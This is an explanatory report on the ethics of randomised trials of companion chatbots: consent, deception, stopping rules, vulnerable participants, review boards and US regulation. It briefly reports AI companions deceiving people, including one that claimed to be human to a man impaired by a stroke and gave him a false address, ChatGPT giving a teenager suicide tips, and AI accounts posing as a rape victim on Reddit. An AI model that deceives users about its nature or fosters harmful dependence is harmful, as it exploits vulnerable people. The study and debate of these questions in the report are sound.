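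Payment can also keep people in a trial. McKee advises researchers to pay people who leave early for the time they have spent, and warns that very high pay can tempt people into risks they would otherwise refuse. In the Google DeepMind trial of personalisation, Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing all five days. Sessions averaged 26 minutes, so the hourly pay totalled about $43 over the five days, and someone who wanted to quit on the fourth day would have lost little by leaving.

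Researchers testing chatbot behaviour usually have to withhold some information from participants. If they tell people that their chatbot will flatter them, they are no longer testing flattery as people ordinarily encounter it. Researchers can still be honest that they are withholding something. A consent form can say that the chatbot versions differ in style, that some may be more agreeable than others, and that participants will learn at the end which one they had.

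Deception goes further, because it gives people a false belief. In the last session of the Google DeepMind trial, participants suggested unusual uses for a household item, with help from the AI. The researchers led them to believe that their bonus depended partly on how plausible their suggestions were, to see whether they would still accept impossible ideas from the AI. This deception seems mild, because the bonus was small and the task didn't involve their private lives. Telling someone for a month that their AI confidant is human would be far worse, since the lie might lead them to reveal secrets or fall in love.

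McKee advises researchers not to deceive participants without a strong reason, and to debrief them as soon as data collection ends. Debriefing means explaining the study's purpose and correcting anything false that participants were told. This works well for a false belief about a bonus payment, but it may do little for attachment, because someone can accept that a steering vector produced the chatbot's affection and still miss the chatbot.

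Using the warmer versions in the British trial also made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious. The published measurements end with the last session, so they don't show whether the debriefing reversed this. Researchers could find out by asking participants again a month later. They could also give a random half of participants a fuller debriefing, such as one that shows them how other versions would have answered their own messages.

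### Equipoise and stopping rules

A randomised trial is easiest to defend when experts are uncertain which condition is better, a state called equipoise. If they already knew, researchers would be assigning half the participants to the worse condition. Before the British trial, experts had good reason to be uncertain about relationship-seeking chatbots, because a warm chatbot might have comforted people or made them dependent. There is no such uncertainty about a chatbot instructed to turn people against their families.

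Equipoise is harder to judge when a chatbot has several effects. Experts might agree that a warm chatbot lifts people's mood today and makes them miss it more next month, yet disagree about whether the first effect is worth the second. A board then has to decide whose view counts, and it would be sensible to ask people who use companion chatbots as well as psychologists.

Early results can also resolve the uncertainty partway through a trial. Before the trial starts, researchers write a stopping rule that specifies which results would end it early. Suppose they compare two chatbots every week for four weeks and stop if the difference in distress is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the chatbots are equally safe, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%, because each of the four comparisons could produce one. Requiring a *p*-value below about 0.018 each time brings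 the overall risk back to 5%.

Some extra false alarms may be worth accepting in a safety check, because wasting a study by stopping it mistakenly is better than missing a warning and leaving people with a harmful chatbot. Someone independent of the research team should review the weekly results, since the team may be reluctant to end its own trial.

Trials also need rules for individual participants. A rule that stops the conversations of anyone whose answers suggest clinical depression or anxiety would mostly remove people for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the British experiment on personal advice, roughly 6 to 8% of every group moved into the clinical range for one of these conditions within three weeks, regardless of which type of conversation they had. At that rate, the rule would remove 120 to 160 people from a trial of 2,000.

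It may be right to remove participants from a chatbot that seems to be harming them. However, researchers should keep measuring how these people are doing and count them in their original group. Otherwise, the most harmful chatbot could look safe because the people it harmed are missing from its results. Researchers should also avoid suddenly cutting off someone who is depressed and attached to the chatbot. A team member could contact them first, then move them to a more neutral version.

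### When access ends

When a study of attachment to a chatbot ends, participants lose access to the chatbot they may have become attached to. In the British trial, participants' sadness about the week's conversations ending rose mainly in the last week. Participants in a drug trial can sometimes keep taking a drug that helped, but researchers who suspect that a chatbot fosters dependence can't easily justify letting people keep using it. Sending them to a commercial companion would continue the exposure without any of the trial's safeguards.

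Researchers can at least announce the end date at the start, repeat it in the last weeks and let people keep a copy of their conversations. They could also reduce access gradually, from five days a week to three and then one. Nobody knows whether this helps, because it could give people time to adjust or make each remaining conversation more precious. Since both gradual and sudden endings are reasonable, researchers could randomly assign people to one or the other and check on everyone a month later. The results would also help companies that have to retire a model.

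### Safeguards in two trials

A review process at the UK AI Security Institute and a research ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute approved the study by Kirk and colleagues. In every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Each week they received educational material related to their topic, and at the end of the study they went through a long off-boarding process that explained its aims and offered resources on relationships with AI.

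Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. This is good evidence that sudden, obvious harm was rare or absent. It is much weaker evidence about dependence, because someone who is becoming attached to a chatbot may enjoy every conversation and never have a clear moment to press a button. The weekly questions about distress and reliance were better suited to detecting dependence, provided someone looked at the answers while the trial was running.

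An internal ethics board reviewed the study by Akbulut and colleagues. Before the main trial, the team ran a two-day pilot with 119 people to check that the personalisation worked. They read the conversations and saw that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, so they changed the instructions for all three versions and tested the new ones internally. A pilot of this size is cheap, and reading the transcripts can reveal faults that questionnaires don't cover.

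After the trial, the researchers told all participants, including those who had left early, which version they had used and why the study had been run. Participants could then ask the researchers to permanently delete their questionnaires, messages and other answers. It is important to include people who leave early because they may be the ones who had a bad time.

These safeguards also limit what a trial can find. Because the team told the model not to amplify emotion, the results could not show how a chatbot that does so affects people. Similarly, the British advice experiment used a filter to replace harmful replies, so it could not show the effects of receiving them. The more protections researchers add, the less their findings apply to products without them, so researchers should describe the protections in enough detail for readers to judge the difference.

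### The people trials leave out

The British trial accepted only adults, as did the other three large trials that varied a chatbot's behaviour. This protects children from an experiment but not from the products, and many American children already discuss their feelings or personal problems with AI. Much of the recent legislation on AI companions is about children, so lawmakers are relying heavily on randomised evidence from adults to make rules for teenagers.

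Suppose a chatbot causes a serious problem for one adult in 500 and one distressed teenager in 20. Researchers who tested it only on ordinary adults could correctly report that serious problems were rare among their participants, and the company could quote that finding in an advertisement. The public would learn about the harm to teenagers later, from parents and lawyers.

Trials of the mental health apps Mindsurf, in Mexico, and Kai both recruited people in distress, because researchers had reason to expect that the apps would help them. Trials of features that might be harmful have mostly recruited the general public. Each choice makes sense, but as a result most of the randomised evidence about vulnerable people comes from apps designed to improve mental health, while many vulnerable people use other products.

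US federal rules allow children to take part in research if a parent gives permission and, usually, the child agrees too. They limit risk more tightly when the child has no prospect of benefiting. But a teenager who tells a chatbot things they can't tell their parents probably won't ask them for permission, so a trial will mostly recruit children who can talk openly with their parents.

Researchers could move towards higher-risk groups in steps. They might start with adults, continue with 18- and 19-year-olds, and then invite 16- and 17-year-olds to test only versions that did no detectable harm to the older groups. To include people in crisis, researchers would need a clinician who can respond the same day. They would also need participants' real names and locations, which anonymous online panels don't provide.

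Cognitive impairment, like age, can make people vulnerable. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) described a man named Wongbandue, whose stroke had left him less able to focus. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address at which to meet. The senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine the effects of these products on older people at risk. Excluding everyone with impaired judgement from studies would leave people like him out of the evidence, but some of them can't give valid consent themselves.

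### Learning with less risk

Simulated users are the right place to start because testing with them exposes nobody to harm. A team can run each version of a chatbot through thousands of conversations with simulated suicidal teenagers and discard any version that encourages self-harm before a person uses it. Trials with people are still needed, because a simulated teenager can't become dependent on a chatbot and earlier tests give little reason to trust what simulated users report about their feelings.

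Donated chat logs record past conversations, so studying them doesn't create new relationships with chatbots. They are also one of the few ways to study people who were badly hurt. But researchers can't control who used which chatbot, and they usually have no measurement of how the person was doing beforehand. Reading the logs can also distress the person who donated them, or the family of someone who has died.

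Asking existing users to give up AI for a while is easy to defend if they mostly use ChatGPT for work, but it may not be safe for someone who confides in a companion every night and has nobody else to talk to. A board might approve two days without the companion before it approves two weeks, and let participants end the break whenever they like. However, the most attached users will tend to refuse or drop out, so the results will mainly describe people who could manage without their companion.

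Researchers can also test a protection by assigning it at random. One group uses the product as sold, and the other uses it with an added feature, such as a limit on claims of affection or a suggestion to ring a friend. Nobody receives anything the researchers expect to be worse than the existing product. California already requires operators of some companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break. A company could remind a random half of its adult users every hour and see whether they sleep more or feel less dependent than the other half.

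Such a trial is worth running even when the protection seems obviously good. A reminder might irritate people into ignoring later warnings, and someone in despair might take a sudden change of tone as rejection. The trial's main drawback is that researchers learn only about changes a company is willing to make.

### Who has to review what

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are federal regulations called the Common Rule. They apply to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. Many universities apply the same standards to all their research. Institutional review boards, or IRBs, review studies under these rules.

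The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two chatbot personalities only to decide which one to release can therefore fall outside the rules, both because it uses its own money and because it isn't seeking that kind of knowledge. Maryland law, however, extends the federal requirements to all research on people in the state. Elsewhere, a company can give a warmer chatbot to 200 million people without a review board's approval, although a psychologist with a federal grant may need that approval to test it on 200.

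Some companies have set up their own review bodies. McKee mentions Microsoft Research's ethics programme, established in 2013, and Google DeepMind's review committee, established in 2019. Reviewers should include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics. They should also have no stake in the result, which is difficult to ensure inside a company whose revenue depends on the product. McKee also notes that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if an agreement allows participants to report harm, its legal language may make them afraid to.

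AI researchers often don't report ethical review or consent when they collect data from people. From 2021 to 2023, about 9% of papers at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, collected new data from people. In a check of those papers by a language model, only 25.8% reported independent review and 17.5% reported consent. Review was reported in 53.6% of the NeurIPS papers, compared with 9.9% of the AAAI papers. Some teams may have had approval without mentioning it, so the actual rate of review may be higher.

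Facebook's emotional contagion study shows how an experiment involving two institutions can go without oversight from either. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some of the positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users to see whether other people's moods would affect theirs. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand words. Nobody had asked any of the users to take part. When Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014, they said that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy.

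Cornell University's review board had decided that the study didn't need its approval, because Facebook had collected the data and Cornell's researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern, which noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that the study might not have fully respected the principles of getting consent and letting people opt out. The measured effect was tiny, but the objection would hold even if there had been no effect, because people had no say in whether researchers tried to make them sadder.

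In the second case, an ethics committee did review the plan. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used a language model to estimate the other person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

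The committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. Its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university said it would make its reviews stricter.

The researchers defended the deception as necessary for a realistic test of AI persuasion. It probably made the test more realistic, but the randomised trials on conspiracy beliefs had already shown that AI can change people's minds in conversations they agreed to have. The team could have built a copy of the forum and recruited people to argue there. Some of the people it deceived may also have shared their own experiences in reply to an invented account of rape, and measuring persuasion wouldn't detect that harm.

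### The risk of not running trials

Defenders of experiments reply that companies already change chatbots for everyone at once, without consent, control groups or any plan to find out what happens. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer describes an "A/B illusion", in which people may accept a company giving everyone version A, or everyone version B, but object when it assigns the two at random to learn which is better. The random comparison exposes fewer people to the worse version than releasing that version to everyone would.

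An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a feature raises the share of users who develop a serious problem from 1% to 1.5%. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to detect the increase reliably, and it would be expected to harm about 39 of those given the feature. Releasing the feature to 100 million people without testing it would harm 500,000.

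But the 39 people would have been harmed by researchers who recruited them, gave them the feature and owed them protection, not by a company they chose to do business with. A company's carelessness towards its customers doesn't cancel that duty. The comparison also assumes that the company would see the result and withdraw the feature. If it would release the feature anyway, the trial would harm 39 more people without preventing any harm to customers.

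The two positions are more compatible than they may seem. Releasing a powerful social product to millions of people without studying it is the larger wrong, but researchers can do most of what is needed to remedy it by studying people who already use the product and testing ways to make it safer. Newly exposing people to a feature is easier to justify when the feature is already common, participants are adults who understand what they are agreeing to, and somebody has committed to act on the result. The British trial largely meets these conditions, because the typical model released in 2025 already showed some degree of relationship-seeking behavior and the participants were consenting adults. The same conditions would rule out building a companion more addictive than any on the market to see how addictive it could be.

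### Company data and private conversations

Researchers at AI companies are best placed to study existing users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published useful analyses of their own logs, but they chose the questions, and outsiders can't check how they classified the conversations. Public collections such as WildChat contain only conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access, and most of those are very different from a year of conversations with one companion.

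The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It lets approved researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks to society. Lawmakers wrote it mainly with social media, online shops and search in mind. A small companion app would be below the threshold, and a chatbot that holds private conversations may not meet the definition of a platform.

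Independent researchers could study conversation logs without receiving copies of them. They could write an analysis and have the company run it on its own computers and share only the totals. An outside auditor could check that the company ran the right code on the right data. Users who agreed could also answer questionnaires, so that the analysis would connect their conversations with how they were doing. The researchers would need a contract that lets them publish whatever they find.

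In the British trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions, which Kirk and colleagues describe as worrying for privacy and security. Removing names from such conversations is not enough to protect participants' privacy. For example, a log might show that its writer is a nurse who has twins and divorced within the past year. If 1 in 50 adults in a city are nurses, 1 in 60 have twins, and 1 in 100 divorced within the past year, and these facts are unrelated, only one adult in 300,000 fits all three. A city with that many adults may have only one such resident.

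If a woman donates her chat logs with an AI companion, they could include her partner's failings and her sister's secrets, though neither of them agreed to be studied. Researchers can't realistically get consent from everyone a user mentions. They can avoid quoting conversations, delete passages about other people that the study doesn't need, and refuse to let the AI company reuse donated logs for training.

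Anonymity can also conflict with safety. If a program finds a suicidal message in a log with no name attached, nobody can help the person who wrote it. Researchers who study live conversations have to decide beforehand whether they will be able to identify people in danger, and tell participants what they decided. Researchers who use old logs should be equally clear that nobody is watching for emergencies.

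Even if a team deletes a participant's messages, it can't remove that person's data from an average it has already published. McKee therefore advises researchers to tell participants after what point they can no longer withdraw their data.

### What regulators ask companies to show

American states have acted faster than Congress to regulate chatbots. In June 2026, MLex (2026) counted at least seven states that had passed restrictions on how chatbots interact with children, and at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies. The laws differ greatly in how much evidence they require.

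California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover a general assistant that people also confide in. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

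From July 1, 2027, each operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols. The office will publish data from these reports.

A count of referrals is very hard to interpret. If one company reports 10,000 and another 1,000, the first may have more users, more distressed users, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. The number of users would help to separate these explanations, but the law limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include it. Companies also don't have to report how many suicidal users their chatbots missed, or what happened to the users they referred.

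The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* discusses similar wording in several states and notes that none of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. An operator could more easily defend its methods as evidence-based if it tested its detector on real conversations labelled by clinicians, and published both the share of cases it caught and the share of its warnings that were wrong.

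An earlier draft of the law would have produced better evidence than the enacted text, which omits two of the draft's requirements. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft required regular third-party audits and counts of how often either the user or the chatbot brought up suicidal thoughts.

California brought audits back for children's safety a year later. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law limits how long children can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it. Operators must also assess risks to children every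 year and undergo an independent audit, but the audit reports are confidential (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

Confidentiality may make companies more open with their auditors, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the auditors' methods or combining results from several products. A public summary with standard measures, such as how many children exceeded the time limit and how many alerts were false, would reveal few trade secrets.

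Parental alerts also need studying, because they could save a child's life or teach children not to tell a chatbot that they are suicidal. Researchers could compare changes in California with changes in states that have no such rule, using surveys that ask teenagers whom they tell about suicidal thoughts. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. If some companies choose the second option, adults in California will get time limits designed for children, and researchers may be able to study how those limits affect them.

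The broadest demand for evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. It also asked how they make money from engagement, develop characters and use what people write. The order went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Replika's developer.

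The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that such studies often take years. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that they usually take about five years, but that data was already arriving and he expected to publish a report in 2027. He had kept the number of companies small so that the report wouldn't be out of date by the time it was published. He also wanted to understand the market before bringing cases over companion chatbots.

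The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas, described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, are part of a different investigation.

| Source of the demand | What companies must provide | Who will see it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC study | How they test for and monitor harm, earn money from engagement and use conversations | The agency, which plans a public report | Data arriving by June 2026; report expected in 2027 |
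| SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals; protocols for suicidal thoughts | A state office, which will publish data | Signed in October 2025; reports begin July 1, 2027 |
| SB 1119 | Yearly assessment of risks to children; independent audit | Auditors and the state; audit reports are confidential | Signed September 10, 2026 |

None of the three requires a company to run a randomised trial or measure whether its users become lonelier or more dependent. The federal study could still reveal a great deal, because companies may have internal experiments that outsiders have never seen. But its questions are about what companies already do, so a company that has never measured loneliness or dependence can truthfully answer that it has no results.
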